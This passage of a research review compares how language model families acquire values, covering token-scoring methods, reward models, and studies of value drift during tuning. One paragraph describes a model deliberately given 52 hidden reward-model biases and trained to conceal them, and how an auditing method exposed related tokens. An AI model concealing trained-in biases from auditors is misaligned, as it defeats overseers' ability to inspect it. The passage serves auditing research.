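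As a result, no one can place several model families at fixed points on a line so that the distances between them equal their MWLR scores. In some cases even the order breaks down. Take these three invented models:

| Model | Freedom | Love | ln(Freedom / Love) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025 | 0.40 | −2.77 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.51 | −1.63 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.69 | −1.02 |

The MWLR of "Freedom" minus the MWLR of "Love" shows which way one model leans compared with another. The difference is about 0.02 from A to C (0.317 − 0.297), from C to B (−0.160 + 0.181) and from B to A (−0.087 + 0.111). So C leans more towards "Freedom" than A, B more than C, and A more than B. These comparisons form a cycle, whereas the raw log-ratio orders the models C, B, A.

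Circular rankings like this arise only when the gaps between models are small, so they don't affect a large gap between two families. Still, MWLR scores compare models in pairs and may not combine into a consistent ranking. Researchers who have chosen their words in advance can avoid this problem by using raw log-ratios. Junk tokens cause trouble only in a search of the whole vocabulary, and a list of agency and communion words contains none.

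### What the procedure requires

A researcher needs the probability of every possible next token from both models. Anyone who can run the models can get these with little compute, because running a model once on a prompt produces probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas a reward model needs a separate run for each token. Access through a company's API is often not enough. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that some providers return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, sometimes as few as five, and that two models' lists may hardly overlap.

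Those gaps matter a great deal for MWLR because the score has no upper limit. Suppose "Freedom" has a probability of 0.5 in Q and is missing from P's top five, the least likely of which has a probability of 0.01. Then MWLR could be anything from 1.0 upwards. The Jensen-Shannon log-ratio would be between 0.173 and 0.185, so the missing probability would make little difference to it.

The two models also need tokens in common. Christian and colleagues found 85,517 tokens shared by Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, about two thirds of Llama's vocabulary and one third of Gemma's. Of the 162 agency and communion nouns in their list, only 82 exist as single lowercase tokens in both. A single-token search misses any word that either model splits into pieces, however often the model would use it. The researchers sometimes average the scores of variants such as "Love" and "love".

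Finally, the prompt has to ask for a value, because the score measures only how two models differ on the next token after a particular piece of text. If the prompt asked for the capital of France, the score wouldn't show how the models differ on freedom or love. Christian and colleagues used 27 wordings of a question about the best thing and 27 of a question about the worst. Few moral questions can be used this way, because few have a one-word answer.

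### Comparing models on ordinary text

Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, uses no value prompt. It compares a tuned model with its base model on ordinary web pages, on the assumption that training shifts the model's predictions even on unrelated text. For example, a model trained on documents about baking may assign "cake" a slightly higher probability in any text.

The researchers run both models on the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web pages, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, they subtract the base model's logit for every token from the tuned model's. A logit is the number a model computes for a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The difference in logits equals the raw log-ratio plus a constant for that position, so it ranks the tokens in the same order. The researchers record the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, then list the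 tokens that made the top 100 most often.

Diff Mining therefore uses the log-ratio that MWLR was designed to replace. It reduces junk by counting across many positions, because a meaningless token may jump at one position but is less likely to do so at thousands. In one model trained on false claims about baking, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions. Taking the average or median difference instead of counting gave noisy results or none. Counting still leaves some junk, such as "addCriterion", "TRGL" and "EMPLARY" in one list of top tokens.

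The most demanding trial used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model with 52 planted biases. Anthropic had trained it on synthetic documents claiming that reward models prefer certain things, such as chocolate in recipes, even when it is unsuitable. The model was then trained further to hide these biases. In an earlier version of this exercise, not every team of human auditors succeeded, even after tens of hours.

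On ordinary web text, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "AI" appeared most often, ranking in the top 100 at about 60% of positions, which fits the common theme of the documents. "Kotlin", a programming language, appeared at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. "Aluminum" and "atomic" matched a bias towards quoting the atomic numbers of chemical elements. Multilingual text raised words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and a set of school mathematics problems raised "odds", which matched a bias about how to write probabilities.

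These tokens indicate the subject of a bias but not the preference itself. The bias behind "Kotlin" is that reward models penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code, which no one could work out from the word alone. The researchers also matched tokens to biases they already knew. An auditor without a list of those biases would have to guess which of the top tokens mattered, and the top tokens include common words such as "to", "and" and "with".

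A second experiment measured how much the tokens help someone who doesn't know what the model was trained on. Kocher and colleagues took small Qwen models trained on the false baking claims, either alone or mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text to dilute the signal. They gave the tokens to an automated investigator built on GPT-5, which could also question both models. At every level of dilution, the investigator identified the subject of the training better with these tokens than with tokens from Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method based on the models' internal states.

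The result that comes closest to showing a value involves a model that acquired a strong preference for cats by training on lists of numbers from another model. Its training data never mentioned animals, yet its top tokens on web text included "cats", "kitten" and "pet". A learned preference can therefore show up even when no one asks about it, at least when it is strong and recent.

Diff Mining would be difficult to apply to Llama and Gemma. It needs two models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, although Kocher and colleagues think that matching tokens across vocabularies might solve this. It also relies on the two models being nearly alike, so that whatever rises consistently is a product of the tuning. Models from unrelated families differ a little in almost everything, so a leaning towards "Freedom" over "Love" would have to be distinguished from differences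 in spelling, layout and subject matter.

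## The view that model families inherit different values from pretraining

On this view, Gemma and Llama already lean towards different values when pretraining ends, and later models built from them keep part of that leaning. If so, the split between "Love" and "Freedom" should appear in reward models from several developers, in the instruction-tuned models they were built from, and in the pretrained models before those. Researchers gathered the evidence in that order.

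### Every token in ten reward models

Christian and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search and applied it to ten reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard that ranks them by how well they pick the better of two responses. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Scoring every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" produced roughly 1.8 million scores across the ten models.

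The sharpest contrast was between two models that the developer Ray2333 trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model, with 2 billion parameters, gave its highest scores to forms of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". It also scored "sonder" highly, a word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model, with 3 billion parameters, scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to scraps of computer code.

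This pair is a vivid example but not a typical one. In the Llama-based model, "LOVE" scored 3.25, only 0.11 below "freedom", where scores ranged from −11.4 to 3.4. Four of the other five Llama-based models ranked a form of "Love" first, and the fifth ranked "LIFE" first and "LOVE" second. All four Gemma-based models ranked "LOVE" first. The top-ranked word therefore distinguishes the families poorly, and any general difference must appear in the rankings of whole groups of words.

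Christian and colleagues (2026) also measured how closely the overall rankings followed the base model. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two models put every pair of tokens in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. They then tested whether pairs that shared a base model had more similar rankings, and found that a shared base model accounted for 27% of the variation in similarity (R² = 0.27).

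The 27% includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany a shared base model. The 2025 analysis also considered developer, number of parameters and leaderboard position. When all four factors were in one regression, closeness on the leaderboard accounted for almost all of the effect, and base model was no longer significant at the 5% level. A stepwise procedure, which adds and drops factors to find the best combination, kept both leaderboard position and base model, with coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05. These two factors are hard to separate because three of the Gemma-based models ranked 2, 3 and 5, while all the Llama-based ones ranked between 10 and 20. The analysis also covered the whole vocabulary, including code and word fragments, so it measures general similarity rather than similarity in values.

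### Fifty-four questions

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues narrowed the question to whether the same ten reward models differ by family on words for agency and communion. They built 27 positive questions by combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for one word. They built 27 negative questions the same way, using "worst", "most bad" and "most terrible" as the adjectives.

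For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success", "skills" and "capability" higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "love", "friends" and "relationships" higher. Both differences reversed for the negative questions. The statistical test for this pattern is a test of the three-way interaction between word category, base model and type of question. The following median ranks, where 1 is the top, are invented to illustrate this interaction.

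| Question | Family | Agency | Communion | Agency minus communion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest | Gemma | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Greatest | Llama | 40 | 42 | −2 |
| Worst | Gemma | 38 | 46 | −8 |
| Worst | Llama | 44 | 36 | 8 |

A higher number in the last column means a stronger lean towards communion words as answers. Gemma's number is 22 above Llama's for "greatest" and 16 below it for "worst", so the interaction is 22 − (−16) = 38. If Gemma favoured communion words equally for both questions, its number would be 22 above Llama's both times and the interaction would be zero. In the real data, the interaction was significant at p < .001. A general preference for certain words can't explain the result, because the difference between the models reverses with the question.

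The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the family averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Christian and colleagues call this a medium effect, though by the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The families overlap a great deal. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a rank drawn at random from the family with the higher average would exceed one drawn from the other about 61% of the time.

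The difference is easier to see among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In the Gemma-based models, an average of 5 were communion words, such as "Compassion" and "Harmony", and none were agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, such as "Freedom" and "Opportunity". Even there, the agency words ranked lower, with an average position of 6.67 compared with 3.75 for the communion words. Christian and colleagues argue that the top tokens matter most because training pushes a language model towards high-scoring responses. This is reasonable, but they did not test it by training language models on these ten reward models.

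The moral foundations gave a less consistent picture. The table shows which family ranked each foundation's words higher.

| Foundation | "Greatest" questions | "Worst" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |
| Fairness | Llama | No significant difference |

Only the ranking of care words reversed when the question changed from the best thing to the worst thing. A model that ranks authority words higher in both cases may just treat them as more plausible answers to any such question, so its ranking doesn't show that it values authority. The result for care adds little independent support, because care and communion are closely related. The strongest evidence for a difference in values therefore concerns one contrast, between individual goals and relationships.

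Christian and colleagues had noticed that contrast in the same ten models in 2025, so testing those models again was not a fully independent check. But the new study used many more questions and a word list that psychologists had compiled for other purposes. The researchers also reexamined the 2025 scores, which covered verbs and adjectives as well as nouns, and saw the same trends for agency and communion. Those scores came from two questions, too few for a statistical test, but the trends suggest that the result doesn't depend on using nouns.

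### Family or size?

A more serious problem is that the models in the two families differed in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and the other had 2 billion. Five of the six Llama-based models had 8 billion and the other had 3 billion. Comparing the families therefore largely means comparing 27-billion-parameter models with 8-billion-parameter ones, and the statistical model that Christian and colleagues describe has no term for size. Two of the three large Gemma-based models are also successive versions of one model from the developer Skywork, so there are fewer than ten independent cases.

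The two Ray2333 models are some evidence that size alone doesn't explain the difference, since they are close in size and still differ in the expected direction. But they are only one pair, and their developer used a training method that preserves more of the original language model than most methods do, which may have kept inherited differences unusually large.

Comparing the underlying language models is a better way to test whether size explains the difference between families. Christian and colleagues ranked the 82 shared agency and communion nouns by their log-probability in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The Gemma model is the smaller one in this comparison, whereas most of the Gemma-based reward models were larger than the Llama-based ones. If size alone produced the lean towards communion, Llama should have shown it. Instead, the instruction-tuned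 Llama ranked agency words higher and the instruction-tuned Gemma ranked communion words higher, with the same reversal for "worst". A later comparison of tuned models from both families found "Freedom" scoring above "Love" in all 21 combinations of sizes. Size may still affect how large the difference is, but it is a poor explanation of its direction.

### From tuned models back to pretrained ones

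Christian and colleagues repeated the test on the pretrained versions of the same two models and found the same interaction. The F statistic, which compares the size of a pattern with the random variation around it, was 58.3 for the tuned pair and 43.2 for the pretrained pair. Chance alone would very rarely produce values this large (p < .001 for both).

These figures show that the pattern holds across different wordings of the question. Each analysis used 216 medians, one for each combination of 54 questions, two models and two word categories. All 54 questions are variants of "what is the best thing?" or "what is the worst thing?" Because the analyses included only one model from each family, a large F is weak evidence about whether other Gemma or Llama models would behave the same way.

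Partial η² is the share of variance that the interaction accounts for once the other effects are set aside. It equals F / (F + 208), where 208 is the number of medians minus the eight group averages. It is about 22% for the tuned pair and 17% for the pretrained pair. On this measure, the pattern was already strong before tuning, but the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much tuning added.

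In the pretrained models, the ranking may mostly order words that the model would rarely use to begin an answer. In 2025, Christian and colleagues listed the most probable first tokens for several Gemma models. For the pretrained Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the top twenty were mainly openers and fillers such as "The", "Well" and "Um", and did not include "Love". In the tuned version, "Love" came first, closely followed by "Life", "Hope" and "Connection". So a user would see little of the small model's preference for communion words before tuning made it visible. In the largest pretrained Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, "Love" was already first.

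Unlike the noun ranking, MWLR covers every token the two tuned models share, so the researchers did not have to decide beforehand which values to look for. For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" had the highest score towards Llama, at +0.504. "Love" had the second strongest score towards Gemma, at −0.386, after a marker for bold text. Christian and colleagues conclude that agency versus communion may be among the largest differences between the two models.

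The MWLR result is strong for two particular words, but the rest of the list gives much weaker support for the categories they stand for. The next tokens on the Gemma side were "Hope" (−0.048), "Life" (−0.039) and "Connection" (−0.026). On the Llama side, they were "That" (0.295) and the fragments "Un" (0.143) and "Cur" (0.075). "Friend" (0.061) and "Har" (0.060) were also on the Llama side, and they are probably the beginnings of the relationship words "Friendship" and "Harmony".

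### Why the pretrained result matters most

The results from the reward models, the tuned language models and the MWLR scores could all have been the same even if pretraining had no effect on values. Google and Meta used different data to turn their pretrained models into assistants. Google's examples may have been warmer and Meta's may have emphasized independence more, and the reward models may have inherited that difference. Only the comparison of pretrained models shows that this cannot be the full explanation, because the difference was already there before tuning began.

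A difference between families before tuning may not cause the difference after it, since tuning could in principle erase the original leaning and replace it with a similar one. Inheritance is the simpler explanation, because the same categories differ in the same direction in the pretrained models, the tuned models and the reward models. But demonstrating inheritance requires training both families identically. Christian and colleagues did this with reward models and found that the gap narrowed but often did not close.

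The result from the pretrained models also leaves open which part of pretraining caused the difference. Google and Meta chose different text, filtered it differently, split it into different tokens and trained different architectures on it. Any of these choices could have made "love" more probable in one model and "freedom" in the other. The relevant text need not discuss values. If a pretraining corpus contained many conversations with AI assistants, for instance, the model could have picked up an assistant's habits before the official tuning began. Christian and colleagues say that researchers will need tools for examining a model's internal workings to learn exactly how the values are inherited.

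The evidence also doesn't show that the families' values differ overall. Two models trained separately will differ in many ways, and a researcher who looks at enough categories will find some that separate them. The evidence for a difference in agency and communion is stronger than that, because the pattern reverses when the question is reversed and appears at several stages of training. But the finding covers only one pair of values, measured before tuning in one small model from each family.

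### Other families and other measures

Other groups have asked related questions with different models and tests. The closest to a controlled experiment is *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), which studied cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement like those seen in people. One test, for anchoring, checked whether a model recommended a larger allocation after a question that mentioned the figure 74%.

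Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models, OLMo with 7 billion parameters and T5 with 11 billion. They tuned each model separately on OLMo's instruction dataset, Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and on T5's, Flan, which draws on more than a thousand language tasks. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced twelve tuned models. They then scored each one on 32 biases and tested whether the results grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction data.

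The pretrained model clearly mattered more than the instruction data in how the models grouped. The silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for no separation, was 0.104 when the researchers sorted the models by pretraining, 0.028 when they sorted them by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on shared datasets showed the same pattern. Even 0.104 is a low score, however, so the groups overlapped heavily.

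The swap used the same instruction data for both pretrained models, a control missing from the comparison of Gemma and Llama. It also suggests that pretraining may influence how a model responds to tuning even when the pretrained model itself scores near zero. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and pretrained T5 scored −0.03. After each model's original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, and most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction associated with their pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues don't know which part of pretraining is responsible either, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text.

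Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied the balance between honesty and kindness, which is closer to values. In their scenarios, someone asks for an opinion on a cake they baked or a poem they wrote, which the speaker has privately rated from one to five stars. The language model chooses among eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing honest or kind.

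Researchers trained a Llama 3.1 model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on each of two preference datasets with each of two training methods, for eight runs in total. In every setting, Qwen gave more weight than Llama to conveying the truth and less to appearances. A dataset that emphasised harmlessness increased the weight on the listener's feelings, but the preference data mostly shifted both models without narrowing the gap between them. The exception was the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, which ended near 0.7 for both models on both datasets under one of the training methods.

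This supports the idea that the choice of starting model has lasting effects, and it doesn't rely on one-word answers. It supports the claim about pretraining less directly, because Murthy and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, so the gap between Qwen and Llama could have come from the tuning that Alibaba and Meta had already done.

Pretraining gives models at least the concepts that moral preferences depend on. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 pretrained and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each moral foundation, such as care, they averaged a model's internal state over short scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for other scenarios. This gave a direction in the model's internal space that represents the foundation. The directions were already distinct in the pretrained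 models, and later training changed some of them. However, a model can distinguish care from authority without favouring either, and finding this structure in every family does not explain why the families would rank values differently.

Reward models also inherit tendencies that have little to do with values. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) cite work by Malik and colleagues in which reward models ranked responses from language models of their own lineage slightly higher. Fein and colleagues also tested five reward models, built on Llama, Qwen and the older DeBERTa. All five tended to prefer a confident wrong answer to a wrong answer that began by admitting uncertainty, regardless of base model. The DeBERTa-based model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them. They link that reversal to training data that developers had selected to remove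 the preference for length.

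## The view that later training sets a model's values

On this view, pretraining leaves a model able to write from many points of view, and instruction tuning and preference training determine which of them the assistant adopts. If so, a model's values should change considerably between training stages, and two copies of the same pretrained model should end up with different values after training on different data. Researchers have found both. They mostly measured full replies or survey answers, so their results give little direct evidence about the words "Freedom" and "Love", but these measures are closer to what users read.

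### How instruction data changes a model's stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout their later training and asked each copy 550 questions about 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. Each copy wrote five replies to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each reply supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 replies and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

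Instruction tuning changed these averages quickly, in a direction that depended on the dataset. Bhatia and colleagues tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot. The probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When they tuned the same pretrained model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral reply rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive reply rose by 0.15. These changes matched the datasets, in which 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

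This is the best evidence for the view. Both tuned models started from identical parameters, so the difference between them can't come from pretraining. Nobody compiled WildChat or Alpaca to teach a position on immigration, so a developer could unintentionally give a model a value profile by choosing one set of everyday examples over another.

Preference training usually changed the models' values less than instruction tuning did. Bhatia and colleagues trained the tuned models further on two popular preference datasets with three algorithms: conventional reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, direct preference optimisation, and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift", but some of the changes they measured were larger than that suggests. On one dataset, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.27 for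 climate change and by 0.18 for immigration, both more than the 0.15 from tuning on Alpaca.

They attribute the generally small changes to the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets, which tend to take the same stance and differ in style. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive response was preferred, direct preference optimisation raised a Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. Conventional reinforcement learning left it unchanged, probably because the KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. When the opposing response was preferred, direct preference optimisation shifted the model only partly towards opposition. Preference training can therefore change values if the pairs differ in values, but the result also depends on the algorithm and the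 model's initial stance.

### Olmo 3 at five stages

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developer releases the training data and a copy of the model from every training stage. In 2026, researchers measured the values of the 7-billion-parameter version after each of five stages: pretraining, supervised tuning on reasoning examples, supervised tuning on ordinary instructions, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

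The researchers used 43,960 queries, each of which sets two values from a list of 265 against each other without naming them. An invented example is a request to reproduce a chapter of a recent novel, which sets helpfulness against intellectual property rights. Each query comes with 14 sample responses, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favour of each value. A judge model compared Olmo's reply with these samples and placed it on a scale for each value. The value with the higher position won. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the wins and losses to give every value a score.

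The scores changed most during instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation, less during reasoning tuning, and least during reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had little effect because it rewarded only answers a program could check. Instruction tuning made the model more cautious, favouring values such as "trauma responsiveness". Direct preference optimisation then reversed much of this and made the model favour values such as "luxury" and "goal orientation" more.

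The large effect of preference training seems to conflict with the small one in *Value Drifts*, but the two studies may be measuring different things. Two responses can take the same position on immigration and still differ in how readily they go along with a risky request, and that difference matters a great deal in the Olmo test. In both studies, the model's starting point matters. When the Olmo researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels on a set of preference pairs, so that training rewarded caution, the model's values changed more than with the original labels. The instruction-tuned model was already cautious, and it was easier to make it more cautious than less.

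### How much of the ranking is refusal

In the Olmo test, the sample response that most strongly favours a value is often a refusal. For instance, the response most favourable to intellectual property rights may be to decline the request. The researchers therefore gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable sample responses that were refusals, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of a model's ranking of the 265 values can thus depend on how willing it is to refuse, and a model that learns to decline more requests will appear to gain many values at once.

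The researchers then wrote new queries that were unlikely to provoke refusals, and none of the sample responses were refusals. Changes in the value scores still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. This suggests that later training changes a broader tendency towards caution, of which refusing is one part. Olmo did change, but in far fewer than 265 separate ways. We can also learn little from this change about agency and communion, because a model has no reason to refuse a question about the greatest thing ever.

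### Survey answers from 106 models

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes. They placed each question in 625 invented situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. They converted the answers into scores on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, achievement, benevolence and tradition. A model's score for a value is essentially its average answer to the questions linked to that value.

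A majority vote among five language models determined which questions were linked to which values, and some of the links are odd. All five models linked stimulation and conformity to a question about the importance of friends. Benevolence, which Schwartz's theory defines as concern for the welfare of people close to oneself, would be a more natural choice. A model whose answers favour relationships could therefore score high on the wrong value.

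Zhang and colleagues claim that advanced models "converge on a highly concentrated, idealized value core" at the edge of the human range, and they attribute this largely to how developers train assistants. If this were true of models in general, it would support the idea that later training overrides differences left by pretraining. Their table of representative models supports a narrower claim. Of 12 closed-source models, 9 were closest to the same type of human respondent, but 6 of those 9 were OpenAI's GPT models. Only 1 of the 10 open models was closest to that type. Distances from the human average ranged from 0.41 to 1.51, and the paper also discusses how values differ between models. The spread of answers is consistently narrow only within a single model.

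The small open models don't consistently group by family either. Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, both with 3 billion parameters, have the same top three values in the same order: achievement, benevolence and hedonism. The top three for the Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters are self-direction, achievement and stimulation. One match could be a coincidence, but family is clearly not the only factor that affects results on this measure.

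The comparisons of pretrained and tuned versions give more direct evidence about the role of later training. Zhang and colleagues reduced the ten scores to a two-dimensional map and recorded each model's distance and direction from the human average.

| Model | Distance, pretrained | Distance, tuned | Direction, pretrained | Direction, tuned | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 | 1.8 | 12.7° | 12.3° | 0.4° |
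| Llama 3 8B | 2.3 | 4.9 | 6.6° | 6.5° | 0.1° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 7.7 | 6.1° | 12.6° | 6.5° |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 0.9 | 8.0° | 89.4° | 81.4° |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.9 | 6.2 | 16.8° | 82.8° | 66.0° |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.4 | 8.6° | 64.1° | 55.5° |
| Qwen 3 4B | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.2° | 5.2° | 5.1° |

Tuning changed the direction of the Llama 3.2 models by 81.4° and 66.0°, and of every earlier Llama model by less than 7°. Zhang and colleagues emphasise 89.4° and 82.8°, which are the tuned models' final directions, not the changes. Tuning can have a large effect without changing the direction much. Llama 3.1 barely turned but ended up more than four times as far from the human average as it started. The Qwen models show no steady trend. Within the Qwen 2.5 generation alone, the changes in direction range from 2.7° to 55.5°.

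The map was made with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar profiles close together but does not preserve distances or angles. A turn of 81° on the map could therefore correspond to a modest change in the original ten scores. A model near the human average, like the tuned Llama 3.2 1B, can also turn through a large angle by moving only a short distance. The table is good evidence that tuning changes survey answers and that its effect varies from one release to the next, but poor evidence of how large the change is.

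### Training a chosen value into a model

The studies above observed what ordinary training did to values. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to instil particular values. They had a language model list the values expressed in each response in four preference datasets. For each of 15 values, including empathy, honesty, justice and deception, they kept the pairs in which only one response expressed the value and treated that response as the preferred one. They used direct preference optimisation to train eight models separately on each of the 15 sets.

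To measure the result, they asked the models to write about political issues in 6,360 different ways and counted the replies that expressed the target value. They also tested instructing the model to express that value. The table gives the average percentage across the 15 values for six of the models.

| Model | No intervention | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretrained | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
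| Llama 3.1, tuned | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2, pretrained | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| OLMo 2, tuned | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Nemo, pretrained | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, tuned | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

Training alone added between 3.5 and 8.9 percentage points in the pretrained models, but less than 2 in the tuned ones. This fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that the first stage after pretraining has the most influence and later preference training has less. But the experiment may understate what preference training can do, because Arora and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

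With both training and an instruction, weakening the penalty for departing from the starting model from β = 0.9 to β = 0.01 also raised the share of replies expressing fairness from 39% to 82%. The formula for the tuned model predicts an increase. Bhatia and colleagues describe the opposite effect of β in their runs of direct preference optimisation, and it is not clear why.

The amount of training data was a poor predictor of how often a value appeared in replies. With the standard β of 0.1, justice appeared in about half of the replies after training on 3,590 pairs, and curiosity in 14% after training on 15,758. The test prompts probably contributed to this difference, because essays on political issues are more likely to discuss justice than curiosity. The value labels are also imperfect. Human annotators confirmed the target value in about 77% of sampled responses overall but in only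 38% of those labelled as empathetic, perhaps because the annotators expect some empathy from any assistant.

Training on one value often changed others. Models trained on creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained on justice expressed fairness. Training on empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse more harmful requests, while training on deception, violence or creativity made them refuse fewer, with creativity having the largest effect. Training on any of the 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and more validating of the user. As with Olmo, later training seems to change groups of related tendencies together, so a developer who trains for one value is likely to change several.

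### Compassion before and after helpfulness training

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether a value can survive unrelated training. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been mid-trained on 3,000 synthetic examples about compassion for animals. Mid-training is an extra round of next-token training between pretraining and instruction tuning. The researchers then tuned one copy of this model on 5,000 general requests and answers from the Dolly dataset and another on 5,000 coding tasks. A judge model scored each copy's full replies to 30 English questions in which animal welfare was at stake.

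The mid-trained model scored 60.2%. The score fell to 35.7% after helpfulness tuning and was 65.2% after coding tuning, the latter a change small enough to be chance. In one question, a farmer asks how to manage wild horses that are damaging the pasture. The helpfulness-tuned model listed culling, fencing and costs, and scored 0%. The coding-tuned model also suggested culling, but it discussed the ethics and offered fertility control and rehoming as alternatives, and scored 100%.

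Reinforcement learning lowered the score even when the training data was about coding. After training on 1,500 prompts, the coding version scored 30.3%, half its original score, and the helpfulness version scored 15.4%. The two versions used different reward models, so the subject of the training data may not explain the whole gap between them.

Some of the loss may have been in general ability rather than compassion. The helpfulness-tuned model scored 22% on the test's control questions, compared with 56% for the mid-trained model, and the Dolly dataset is known to contain errors and poorly written answers. A second test, of general moral reasoning, gave unstable results. On the same 67 English questions, the coding-tuned model led by 25.5 points in one run and by 2.8 in another. Seawell and colleagues did not compare these models with a Llama 3.1 that had never seen the compassion examples,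 so we can't tell whether helpfulness tuning erased the added compassion or only weakened it.

Even so, the fall from 60.2% to 35.7% counts against the idea that a value will last because a model acquired it before instruction tuning. It counts less against the claim that model families inherit values from pretraining, because three thousand examples are a tiny amount of text next to a pretraining corpus, and a leaning that comes from patterns throughout that corpus may be much harder to remove.

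### Change within a model and difference between families

These results concern how much a model changes during training, while the claim about families concerns how much two models differ. As with log-probabilities, training changes the gap between two models only if it affects them differently. The following invented figures show the percentage of replies in which two models put relationships ahead of personal goals.

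| Case | A before | B before | A after | B after | Gap before (B − A) | Gap after (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move equally | 10 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Both reach the same point | 10 | 20 | 65 | 65 | 10 | 0 |
| Training reverses the gap | 10 | 20 | 75 | 50 | 10 | −25 |

In all three cases, later training changes each model by at least 30 points, so someone who followed only one model would conclude that training had transformed its values. But the original difference between the families survives in the first case, disappears in the second and reverses in the third. The experiment by Murthy and colleagues described earlier is close to the first case. They found that preference data shifted both Llama and Qwen but left most of the gap between them in place.

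The evidence in this section therefore refutes the claim that pretraining fixes a model's values, but not Christian and colleagues' claim that model families stay different. The Olmo study can't test that second claim because it followed only one family. A gap between two tuned families also doesn't show that either kept the values it had after pretraining, since both may have changed a great deal in the same direction.

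The WildChat and Alpaca experiment shows that later training can also create a gap that didn't exist after pretraining. Differences in instruction data can't fully explain the gap between Gemma and Llama, whose log-probabilities already differed before tuning, but they could account for much of the gap that users see.

### Can a pretrained model answer the question?

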